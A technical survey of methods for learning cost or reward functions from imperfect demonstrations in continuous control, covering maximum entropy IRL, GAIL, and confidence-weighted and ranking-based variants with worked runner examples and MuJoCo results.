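# Learning costs from suboptimal demonstrations in continuous control

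## How a demonstrator's mistakes enter the learned cost

Inverse optimal control infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of how it moves. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost, a number that penalises each state and action, and an algorithm finds the motion that keeps the total low. Writing down the cost is often the hard part. It is easier to show a robot arm how to pour a glass of water than to specify good pouring in numbers, so the inverse problem starts from the demonstration and works back to the cost. Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit the older term to Kalman in 1964 and the newer one to Russell in 1998. Reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward, which is the negative of the cost that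 control theorists minimise.

Most methods for learning a cost from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator's movements are nearly optimal. This assumption fails when a novice guides a robot arm by hand. Standard fitting procedures cannot separate the novice's mistakes from their preferences, so the learned cost reflects both.

### The inverse problem

For a runner in a physics simulator, the state s is a list of positions, joint angles and velocities, and the action a is a list of joint torques, all of which vary continuously. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability density of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) scores each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that shrinks the contribution of later steps. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return under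 a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would account for recorded trajectories.

A reward that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it explains any demonstration perfectly. More generally, many rewards share an optimal policy, and demonstrations alone cannot distinguish between them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call inferring a reward from demonstrations inherently ill-posed for this reason.

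An early method by Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoids the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as forward speed and energy use, so a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. If the learner's expected totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two expected returns differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length one or less, including the true one. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights, but if the demonstrator is bad, the learner will be about equally bad.

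### The maximum entropy likelihood

Many different distributions of behaviour can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond the match itself. For deterministic dynamics it has a simple form:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

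Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the learned reward, and Z is the total of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but assigns them lower probability the more they reduce the return.

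Fitting the model means choosing the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature average minus the model's own feature average. The fit therefore raises the weight on speed when the demonstrations are faster on average than the model's behavior, and lowers it when they are slower. It stops when the two averages match. Ziebart and colleagues note that the learner then performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. The procedure does not account for whether the demonstrator would have liked to go faster.

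With continuous states and actions, the normalising constant Z becomes an integral over all trajectories and rarely has a closed form. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) write the same model with a negative cost in the exponent. They estimate the gradient by sampling trajectories with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. They also replace the sampling with an optimiser as a convenient approximation. Both methods update the cost by comparing synthesised trajectories with observed ones.

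### A slow runner

A one-dimensional case shows what this matching does to a poor demonstrator. Describe each run by a single number, its speed v, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 5 m/s. Suppose that without any reward all speeds in that range would be equally likely (this is the base distribution), and let the reward be w times v. The model's density is then proportional to exp(wv), and its mean speed is

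mean = 5 / (1 − exp(−5w)) − 1/w

As w approaches zero, the mean approaches 2.5 m/s, the middle of the range. Suppose the runner wants speed but is bad at running, and its demonstrations average 1 m/s. Only a negative w gives a mean that low. At w = −0.96 the mean is −0.04 + 1.04 = 1.00 m/s, so the maximum likelihood weight is about −0.96. This weight implies that the runner dislikes speed. Under the fitted model, standing still is exp(4.8), or about 120, times as likely as running flat out.

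The resulting behaviour depends on how the agent uses the fitted reward. If it samples its behaviour from the fitted model, it will average 1 m/s, as the demonstrator did, but if it maximises the reward, it will stand still, which is worse than the demonstrator's average behaviour.

Modelling the demonstrator as noisier does not correct the sign of w. A common variant multiplies the return by a positive rationality parameter β, with a small β representing a careless demonstrator. The data then determine only the product βw, which is −0.96, so w is negative for every positive β. There is a general proof that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its errors, so the problem is not limited to this model. Someone who watched the runs can supply the missing information by reporting only that the faster ones were better, which is consistent with every positive w but no negative w.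 A ranking loss, which fits the reward to such comparisons, gives a positive w on the same runs.

The negative sign depends on the base distribution, so IRL does not always reverse the demonstrator's goal. If the possible speeds had ranged from 0 to 2 m/s, a mean of 1 m/s would have given w = 0, and with a maximum of 1.5 m/s it would have given a positive w. In a real simulator the natural base distribution is over torques, and random torques mostly leave a runner twitching near the start line. A mean of 1 m/s is fast by comparison, so the fitted weight on speed may well be positive. Whatever the base distribution, the fitted model still matches the demonstrated mean of 1 m/s. Fitting also assigns weights in the same way to any other regularity in the poor runs that the features can express, such as a crouched gait or a lurch to one side.

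### Occasional errors and poor demonstrations throughout

The same arithmetic shows which mistakes the maximum entropy model can tolerate. A competent runner who always runs at about 4.5 m/s yields a weight of about 2.0. If the runner stumbles on one run in ten and manages only 0.5 m/s on those runs, the mean drops to 4.1 m/s and the weight to about 1.08. The fitted preference for speed is weaker, but the weight is still positive, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward will run at full speed. The weight would become negative only if more than half of the runs were stumbles.

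Ziebart and colleagues built their method for roughly this kind of imperfection. Their demonstrators were 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles. Taxi drivers mostly know where they are going, and their occasional detours scatter in different directions. Given a trip's start and end, the most likely route under the learned reward shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. Professional basketball has the same sort of errors mixed into skilled play. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure of 14.3 turnovers per game in the National Basketball Association.

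When demonstrations are poor throughout, the errors don't average out because there is no competent majority to outweigh them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) grants that maximum entropy methods are robust to "limited and occasional suboptimality", but argues that they still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's. For the maximum entropy policy, this follows from the matching condition, but the learned reward is tied less tightly to the demonstrator's performance. Fully maximising the reward learned from the stumbling runner produces running faster than any demonstration, while fully maximising the one learned from the slow runner produces standing still. The person fitting the reward cannot tell which case applies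 without outside information.

More demonstrations of the same quality do not correct the learned cost either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which teleports the agent from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked as if none existed, so each performed poorly, but together they showed how to use all 20. The score is the gap, under the learned reward, between the return of the truly optimal policy and the best achievable return, so zero is perfect. Maximum entropy IRL scored 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. In a second series, where each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last and the twentieth was optimal, the score improved from 0.594 to 0.330.

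Kim and colleagues attribute the flat result to maximizing likelihood, which tends to assign high reward to state-action pairs that demonstrators visit often, whether or not the visits are good. The experiment is small and discrete, but this mechanism does not depend on the grid. The maximum entropy baseline treated all demonstrators as equally reliable, so it could not exploit the differences in skill in the second series.

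### Matching occupancy measures

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of a few features. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that when the cost can be any function, the learner copies the demonstrator's errors more exactly instead of separating them from the aim.

Their main tool is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy π visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

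ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Multiplying the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution. A policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so the policy affects the return only through ρ. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy.

Ho and Ermon start from a version of maximum entropy IRL that looks for a cost under which the demonstrator does well and every other policy does badly, after crediting each policy for its randomness. They prove that if the cost is unrestricted and carries no penalty for complexity, reinforcement learning on the learned cost returns a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The proof covers finite state and action spaces, though their algorithm runs in continuous ones. The cost is the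 dual variable of the constraint that the occupancy measures match. Fitting adjusts the cost of each state-action pair until a learner that is also rewarded for randomness visits every pair as often as the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator takes a wrong action in 5% of visits to some state, the fitted cost therefore makes the learner take the same wrong action in 5% of its visits.

Exact matching is useless in practice. In a continuous space a finite recording misses almost every pair, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever going there. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the algorithm Ho and Ermon propose, replaces the constraint with a penalty for being distinguishable from the demonstrator. A neural network called the discriminator, D(s, a), takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair seems to come from the learner and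 low if it seems to come from the demonstrations. Training looks for a balance point of

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy and λ sets how much that entropy counts. The discriminator's updates push the expression up and the policy's updates push it down. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the state-action pairs.
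2. Update the discriminator so that it better separates those pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost.

When the discriminator is optimal, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL in these terms.

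For any fixed policy, the best discriminator outputs the learner's share of the visits to each state-action pair, D = ρ_learner / (ρ_learner + ρ_demo). In the slow-runner example, if the learner happens to find a way to run at 3 m/s and the demonstrator never went that fast, D is close to 1 there, the cost is near its maximum, and the next policy update slows the learner down. Once the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is one half everywhere and the cost is flat, so the final discriminator provides little information about what the demonstrator wanted. Wu and colleagues state that, given non-optimal demonstrations, GAIL learns a non-optimal policy. The demonstrations enter the objective only through its second term, so that term's weighting determines whose behaviour the learner copies.

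Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the recorded pairs to train a policy that predicts the demonstrated action from the state. It needs no cost function, simulator or reinforcement learning. Its known weakness is drift. A small prediction error takes the learner slightly off the demonstrated path, where its next prediction is a little worse, and the errors compound over a long run. Asking the demonstrator to label the states that the learner reaches reduces the drift, but the policy still depends on the quality of the demonstrations, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. A policy cloned from the slow runner will also run slowly, and it may fall over as well.

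### The usual test bed

Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Three tasks recur in work on suboptimal demonstrations: HalfCheetah (a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane), Hopper (a single leg that must hop without toppling) and Ant (a four-legged body). In all three, the aim is to move forward as fast as possible. Each task has its own reward function, which experimenters hide from the learner and use to compute the true return.

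In the original GAIL experiments, Ho and Ermon trained expert policies on the true cost, recorded short stretches of their behaviour, and reported scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never passed 60%. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses expert demonstrations, with 64 trajectories each for Hopper and two other MuJoCo bodies, and includes cloning and GAIL among its baselines. When the demonstrator is an expert, matching it counts as success, and the scale barely measures the difference between copying behaviour and understanding its purpose.

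Experimenters produce poor demonstrators by stopping training early. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for only 64,000 simulation steps. They saved the policy at regular intervals and recorded one run of 1,000 steps from each saved copy. For the hardest setting, they kept only the worst 9 runs on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, and the worst 12 on Ant. They gave GAIL all of these runs, and gave only the best one to a form of behavioral cloning that needs no action labels. The policies learned by both methods usually travelled no farther than the average demonstration, which is about what the matching results predict.

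Using partially trained agents as demonstrators is easy, provides demonstrations at any skill level, and allows exact scoring with the hidden reward. But it may make the methods look better than they would with human demonstrators. A partially trained agent has been optimizing the same reward that is later used to score it, so the differences between its worse and better runs tend to reflect progress toward the goal. A person can repeat a bad habit in both their best and worst attempts, in which case comparing the attempts does not reveal it.

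Likelihood-based and occupancy-matching methods both infer what is good from how often the demonstrator does it, which is sound only if the demonstrator is nearly optimal. Methods that drop this assumption need other information, such as a person's judgement of individual steps or whole runs, a known way of making behaviour worse, or a record of which attempts failed. These methods can be compared by what information they use in place of near-optimality and whether anyone could supply it outside a simulator.

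## Weighting demonstrations by labelled confidence

In the method proposed by Wu and colleagues, people score a fraction of the demonstrated steps by how likely each is to come from an optimal performer. The scores set how much each step counts in GAIL, the adversarial matching method. Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating because it takes knowledge of good behaviour but not the physical skill, so a basketball fan could score a professional game. They suggest two ways to collect scores: take the share of a crowd that calls a step optimal, or have one person pick a number from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1.

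### What a confidence score measures

Write x for a state-action pair (s, a). An optimal policy supplies a fraction α of the demonstrated pairs, and any number of worse policies supply the rest. Let p_opt and p_non be the occupancy measures of the optimal policy and of the worse policies together, scaled so that each is a probability distribution. The pooled data then follow

p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x)

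The learner sees the pool without knowing which policy produced which pair. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that a pair x came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, it equals the optimal policy's share of the density at x:

r(x) = α p_opt(x) / p(x)

Rearranging gives

p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

Weighting each pair by r(x)/α therefore turns the pool into a sample from the optimal policy. The average of r over the pool is α, so the mean of the labelled scores estimates α, and the weights average 1. If α is 1/3, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and a pair with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. If those are the only two scores in the pool, the high-scoring pairs make up 29% of the data before weighting and 79% after.

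This definition is narrower than how good a step is. Suppose good and bad runners push off from the start line in the same way. The push-off has the same density under both, so its correct score is α, or one third, although nothing is wrong with it. An observer asked whether the push-off was optimal would reasonably answer 1. The correct score also depends on the rest of the pool, because adding poor runs lowers it for every movement that good and poor runners share.

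The mixture also fits some kinds of imperfection better than others. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use the same model and note that it describes how samples enter a dataset and generally differs from the occupancy measure of any single demonstrator. A skilled player who blunders and then recovers well is a hard case for the model. If the optimal policy never reaches the position after the blunder, p_opt is zero there, so the correct score for the recovery is 0, however well the player handled it.

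### Two-step importance weighting

The simpler of the two methods that Wu and colleagues propose is two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL). It puts the weights into the GAIL objective:

E_learner[log D(x)] + E_pool[(r(x)/α) log(1 − D(x))]

The weighted second term equals an average over p_opt, so the ideal solution matches the optimal policy's occupancy measure instead of the pool's.

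When only a few pairs have scores, an average over those pairs alone is unreliable. The first of the two steps therefore trains a classifier to predict scores for the unlabelled pairs. An ordinary classifier would need examples whose source is known, but Wu and colleagues rewrite its loss so that scores are enough. Let g(x) be the classifier's output, ℓ(g) the penalty for that output when the pair is optimal, and ℓ(−g) the penalty when it is not. Substituting the Bayes formulas for p_opt and p_non into the usual loss turns it into

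E_pool[r (ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g))] + E_pool[ℓ(−g)]

The second average contains no scores, so unlabelled pairs can help to estimate it. Wu and colleagues give the unlabelled pairs a share β of that average, equal to their share of the data. Any β between 0 and 1 is correct on average, and using the unlabelled pairs reduces the variance. They use the logistic loss, for which a sigmoid function converts g into a probability. The full procedure is:

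1. Estimate α as the mean of the labelled scores.
2. Train the classifier on labelled and unlabelled pairs.
3. Predict a score for every unlabelled pair.
4. Run GAIL with the weights r/α on all demonstrated pairs, using −log D(x) as the learner's reward.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PN-GAIL* that the total coefficient on ℓ(−g) for a labelled pair, 1 − r − β, can be negative. If 80% of the data are unlabelled, it is negative for every labelled pair with a score above 0.2. A flexible classifier can then keep lowering its loss by calling such pairs optimal with ever greater certainty, while underrating the unlabelled ones. Wu and colleagues had seen their estimated loss become negative and cause overfitting, so they clipped the responsible part at zero. Liu and colleagues add a mirror-image term, which is zero on average, to balance these two effects.

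Liu and colleagues also object to how 2IWIL treats common steps. In their example, a step with a score of 0.2 occurs five times as often as an alternative with a score of 0.8. Its total weight is proportional to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, against 0.8 for the alternative, so the discriminator favours the step with the lower score. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If they are true probabilities of coming from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule implies that the optimal policy itself takes the low-scoring step 1.25 times as often as the other, and an accurate imitator should too. If they are a person's ratings of quality, the objection is right, because 2IWIL can learn to prefer a bad step that is common.

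Liu and colleagues' method, PN-GAIL, adds the term E_pool[(1 − r) log D(x)] to the objective. This raises D on low-scoring pairs, which lowers the reward for imitating them. They report that PN-GAIL outperforms the baselines on six control tasks using only a small subset of labelled scores.

### Matching the whole mixture

In 2IWIL, errors in the predicted scores carry over into the weights. Wu and colleagues designed a second method, generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence (IC-GAIL), to avoid predicting scores at all. It leaves the pool as it is and mixes non-optimal pairs into the learner's own behaviour. With p_θ for the learner's occupancy measure, the mixture is

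p′(x) = α p_θ(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x)

The discriminator compares p′ with the pool p, and the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only if p′ = p. Both sides of this equation contain the term (1 − α) p_non, which cancels and leaves p_θ = p_opt, so the learner has to match the optimal part of the pool.

Nobody has separate samples from p_non, but Bayes' rule again provides a substitute, p_non(x) = (1 − r(x)) p(x) / (1 − α). Labelled pairs with these reversed weights stand in for the missing samples. With α = 1/3, a score of 0.9 now gives a weight of 0.15 and a score of 0.1 gives 1.35. The objective becomes

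E_pool[log(1 − D(x))] + α E_learner[log D(x)] + E_labelled[(1 − r(x)) log D(x)]

Unlabelled pairs enter only through the first term, which needs no scores.

The drawback is slow learning when α is small, because the learner then contributes little to the mixture and its behaviour barely affects the discriminator. For example, suppose the optimal and non-optimal policies visit a state-action pair equally often, and the learner goes from never visiting it to visiting it twice as often as they do. With an ideal discriminator, the reward −log D falls from 0.92 to 0.56 if α is 1/3, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 if α is 0.05. A nearly constant reward provides little signal for reinforcement learning. In 2IWIL, α only normalises the weights, so a small value does not have this effect.

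Wu and colleagues deal with this by keeping the learner's share of the mixture at or above a threshold τ, which they set to 0.7 in every experiment. With that setting, the guarantee no longer holds. If the true α is 1/3, the mixture 0.7 p_θ + 0.3 p_non equals the pool when p_θ is about 48% p_opt and 52% p_non, so a learner that solved the modified problem exactly would spend about half its time on non-optimal behaviour. They acknowledge the bias and observe that IC-GAIL still came close to the optimal policy on four of five tasks, so the support for the method as they ran it is experimental rather than theoretical.

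### Experiments on simulated bodies

For each task, Wu and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and called the result optimal. They saved two intermediate policies along the way and drew the same number of state-action pairs from each of the three, which makes α about 1/3. A random 20% of the pairs received scores. They ran every method with five random seeds and reported true return on the usual scale from 0 (random policy) to 1 (optimal policy). The datasets varied greatly in size:

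| Task | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs | True return of "optimal" policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 2,000 | 3,467 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 1,600 | 3,694 |
| Ant | 120 | 480 | 4,143 |
| Swimmer | 5 | 20 | 349 |
| Hopper | 4 | 16 | 3,251 |

The three baselines were all forms of GAIL. One used every pair and ignored the scores, one used only the labelled pairs and ignored their scores, and one used the labelled pairs with the weights r/α. Adding the weights to the labelled pairs improved the return on every task, so the scores helped even without the unlabelled pairs. The weighted baseline levelled off at about 0.2 on Walker2d but reached at least 0.4 on the other tasks. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which also use the unlabelled pairs, did much better than all three baselines on most tasks. IC-GAIL converged more slowly than 2IWIL, as expected from its reward formula, but Wu and colleagues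 report that its final performance was better.

On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, both methods beat the baselines by a smaller margin. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the confidence information was insufficient there, citing the weighted baseline's weak result. A shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Walker2d had 400 labelled pairs and Hopper had only 4. With 4 labels, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that none came from the optimal policy, and the estimate of α is little more than a guess. It is therefore hard to say how much the scores contributed to the good Hopper result.

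Wu and colleagues ran two further tests on Ant. In one, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to the scores, and both methods still performed well. In the other, they kept only 60% or 20% of the unlabelled pairs, and performance fell as the unlabelled data shrank.

Wang, Du and Xu (2023) later reran 2IWIL and IC-GAIL in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using the normalised true return of each saved policy as the confidence of its demonstrations. This score is cruder than the one in the theory because every pair from the same policy gets the same number. On Ant and Walker2d, 2IWIL did only slightly worse than their proposed method, which infers quality without confidence labels. Both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL clearly beat the methods based on ranked trajectories in that comparison. The earlier weakness on Walker2d may therefore be due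 more to the original setup than to the method, although the scores in the rerun came directly from the hidden reward.

### Whether people could supply the scores

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues simulated the human labeller with a probabilistic classifier that they had trained on the demonstration data. To learn to separate optimal from non-optimal pairs, such a classifier needs to be told which policy produced each training pair, which the learner is not supposed to know. The resulting scores estimate exactly the quantity that the Bayes formula requires, with the right mixing proportions built in, whereas a human labeller would know neither the source of each pair nor the proportions.

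A person would also struggle to judge a single state-action pair, which on Ant consists of 111 numbers describing the body and 8 joint torques. People can judge a clip of movement, but giving every pair in the clip the same score would fail to distinguish its good steps from its bad ones.

The noise test doesn't show whether the method tolerates human labelling errors. Independent errors that average zero leave each pair's expected weight unchanged, so they mostly make training less steady. Human errors are more likely to be shared across similar steps. A labeller who dislikes an unusual but efficient gait will mark it down every time, and collecting more scores from the same person will not correct this. Wang and colleagues also worry that annotators may disagree about how good a demonstration is, and they call the requirement for labelled confidence a strong assumption that is hard to satisfy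 in practice.

Wu and colleagues argue that confidence is easier for people to label than the total reward of a trajectory, which an earlier method asks them to estimate, because many different reward functions share the same optimal policy. That seems right for a labeller who knows what good performance looks like, but the advantage is smaller on a task where nobody has yet performed well.

### Filtering and extrapolating

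Confidence weighting is a form of filtering that picks out the good part of the demonstrations and copies it. The weighted density r(x)p(x)/α is zero wherever p is zero, so no choice of scores can direct the learner towards a step that nobody demonstrated. Extrapolation, by contrast, uses a learned reward to score or produce behaviour better than any demonstration.

Suppose a pool contains runs at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. The best possible filter puts all the weight on the fastest runs, and the learner runs at 1.5 m/s. Extrapolation fits a reward that rises with speed across the three groups, and an agent that maximises it may run at 5 m/s. That reward depends on the trend continuing beyond the data, which nobody has checked, whereas the filtered learner stays close to demonstrated behaviour. Filtering is therefore more cautious, but it requires some demonstrations that are good enough to copy.

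Filtering can be very effective when the pool contains a competent minority, even a small one. Pan and colleagues ran GAIL on mixed data and, as a reference, on only the optimal pairs, which amounts to filtering with perfect labels. When half of the pairs were optimal, the true return on Ant was about 1,390 for the full pool and 5,660 for the optimal subset. When only a tenth were optimal, the returns were about 1,440 and 5,540.

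The same experiments show that "optimal" is a relative term in this literature. In them, GAIL trained on the optimal subset reached a return of about 9,280 on a later version of HalfCheetah. Wu and colleagues' method had recovered the best policy in their pool, but that policy, which they called optimal, scored 3,467 on HalfCheetah. A learner with a perfect 1.0 on their scale would therefore have been far from the best achievable performance.

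Human data usually contain no optimal policy, so researchers must decide which demonstrations to count as optimal. Wang, Du and Xu used ten human demonstrations for a robot task of fitting a nut onto a peg, and counted three as optimal because of their higher accumulated reward. In *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe that most weighting methods need a certain proportion of optimal demonstrations, whereas learning from ranked trajectories needs an accurate order but no minimum quality.

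Weighting individual pairs could in principle let the learner do better than any single demonstration. If one runner starts well and tires, and another starts badly and finishes well, high scores on the good halves could teach the learner a complete good run that neither runner produced. The mixture model does not describe this case because it assumes that one optimal policy produced all the good pairs. The experiments did not test this case either.

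### The discriminator's reward and the underlying cost

2IWIL and IC-GAIL both produce a reward, −log D(x), but it is a training signal and not an estimate of what the optimal demonstrator wanted. With an ideal discriminator, the 2IWIL reward is

−log D(x) = log(1 + p_opt(x) / p_θ(x))

The learned reward is large where the optimal policy goes more often than the learner currently does, so it changes as the learner changes, while the true reward for a step stays the same. It contains information about where the optimal policy goes but not about why it goes there. As in ordinary GAIL, the learned reward becomes flat once the learner's occupancy measure matches the optimal policy's, and it gives no credit for running faster than anyone demonstrated.

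Pan and colleagues show that maximising −log(1 − r(x)), a reward that rises with the confidence score, need not recover the optimal policy even when the scores are exact. The score is a natural candidate for a reward because it does not depend on the learner, but the agent may concentrate on a few high-scoring pairs. With α = 1/3, a pair that the optimal policy visits 1% of the time and the other policies never visit has a score of 1, while a pair that the optimal policy visits 50% of the time and the others 25% of the time has a score of 0.5. An agent that maximises the score will try to stay at the first pair, although the optimal policy rarely visits it. Their proof that the agent recovers the optimal policy requires an added condition that rules out gains from this kind of concentration.

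The weights could instead be used in a method that estimates a reward. Pan and colleagues describe one candidate, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which builds a separate reward term into the discriminator so that the reward can still be used when the environment changes. AIRL assumes expert demonstrations, which weighting the suboptimal ones would approximate. Wu and colleagues suggest that their approach extends easily to such methods, but they did not test this.

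The earlier runner model, with speeds from 0 to 5 m/s and a reward of w times speed, illustrates what such a combination could achieve. If a third of the runs are at 4.5 m/s and the rest at 1 m/s, the unweighted mean speed is 2.17 m/s and maximum entropy IRL gives w of about −0.16, a reward that favours slower running. Weighting the runs by perfect confidence scores, 1 for fast runs and 0 for slow ones, raises the mean to 4.5 m/s and w to about 2.0. Labelled confidence can therefore correct the sign of the learned reward if the pool includes some competent runs.

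The correction depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a cautious labeller gives every fast run 0.6 and every slow run 0.4. The fast runs then carry 43% of the total weight, the weighted mean is exactly 2.5 m/s, and the fitted w is zero. The labeller ranked the runs correctly, and a ranking loss applied to the same judgements would give a positive w.

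## Inferring demonstration quality without confidence labels

The weighting scheme of Wu and colleagues requires people to score individual steps. Later methods get the weights, or a substitute for them, from information that is easier to collect: a ranking of a few runs, the learner's own progress during training, or a record of who gave each demonstration. Each method also assumes something about how good behaviour differs from bad, and most of these assumptions fail when the demonstrators keep making the same mistake.

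### Weights learned from a few rankings

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, give every demonstrated state-action pair a weight and adjust the weights during training. Their method, CAIL, uses two losses. The inner loss is the ordinary training loss of AIRL, the adversarial method with a separate reward term, computed on the weighted demonstrations. The outer loss measures how far the learned reward disagrees with a ranking of a few trajectories. With θ for the parameters of AIRL's networks and w for the weights, each round has three steps:

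1. Take a trial step on the inner loss, which moves θ to θ′.
2. Move each weight in the direction that lowers the outer loss at θ′.
3. Return to θ and take the real step with the new weights.

A pair therefore gains weight if imitating it more would lead to a reward that puts the ranked trajectories in better order.

To compute the outer loss, CAIL adds up the learned reward along each ranked trajectory and compares the totals for every pair. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better trajectory has the higher total, and otherwise adds the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues ranked ten of the 200 trajectories (5%) in each task, which gives 45 pairs. They ranked them by true return, so the ranking contained no human error. CAIL thus needs a ranking of a few whole trajectories instead of scores for single steps.

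The demonstrations for Ant and for Reacher, a simulated two-link arm, came in equal parts from an optimal policy and four partly trained ones. In the other two tasks a robot arm, simulated or real, carried a bottle around an obstacle to a platform. Zhang and colleagues scripted those demonstrations, which ranged from near-optimal paths to collisions. The average true returns after training were:

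| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL, unweighted | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| Reward fitted to the ranked runs alone (T-REX) | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,933.9 | −2,003.7 |
| Reference policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

CAIL did best on all four tasks, although its lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). 2IWIL was also at a disadvantage because it needs confidence scores of the right size, and Zhang and colleagues gave it evenly spaced scores derived from the ranks. The comparison shows that CAIL makes better use of a ranking, but not how it would compare if 2IWIL had accurate scores. When Zhang's team removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data, CAIL still did best, this time by a significant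 margin.

Ranking more trajectories hardly improved CAIL's return on Reacher, which was −8.0 with two ranked trajectories and −7.8 with all 200. Two trajectories give only one comparison, which cannot determine thousands of weights by itself. Perhaps the demonstrations already fell into distinct groups, and the comparison only indicated which were better.

CAIL's theoretical guarantees concern the ranking, not the true return. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if the inner and outer gradients point in similar enough directions and the learning rate is small. If the outer loss is also convex in the weights, the weights approach those that best reproduce the ranking, but many different rewards can put ten trajectories in the right order.

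### Weights from the learner's own training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, use nothing beyond the demonstrations. Their method, weighted GAIL (WGAIL), starts from the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more return action a brings in state s than the demonstrators' average action there. They show that the weights exp(A/β) turn the pool into a sample from a better policy, where a larger β keeps that policy closer to the demonstrations. Computing the advantage requires the true reward, so they substitute log π(a|s), the log-probability that the demonstrators take the action. The weight then depends only on the discriminator D and the learner's policy π_θ, which GAIL trains anyway:

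w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1) π_θ(a|s)]^(1/(β + 1))

The substitution equates good actions with common ones. The weighted demonstrations then follow the demonstrators' action probabilities raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled, which makes common actions more common. Setting β = 1 squares the probabilities. Suppose that in some state the demonstrators take the good action 30% of the time and split the other 70% evenly among ten mistakes. Squaring gives the good action 65% of the weight. If the 70% is instead one mistake that they all make, that mistake gets 84%.

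Wang and colleagues rely on the first of these cases. They argue that optimal behaviour has regular patterns and clusters together, while mistakes often differ from one another. They mixed equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and an early checkpoint, then measured how far the trained agent ran. WGAIL covered 182 units on Ant and 190 on HalfCheetah, compared with 114 and 85 for GAIL. When only an eighth of the Ant data was optimal, both methods failed.

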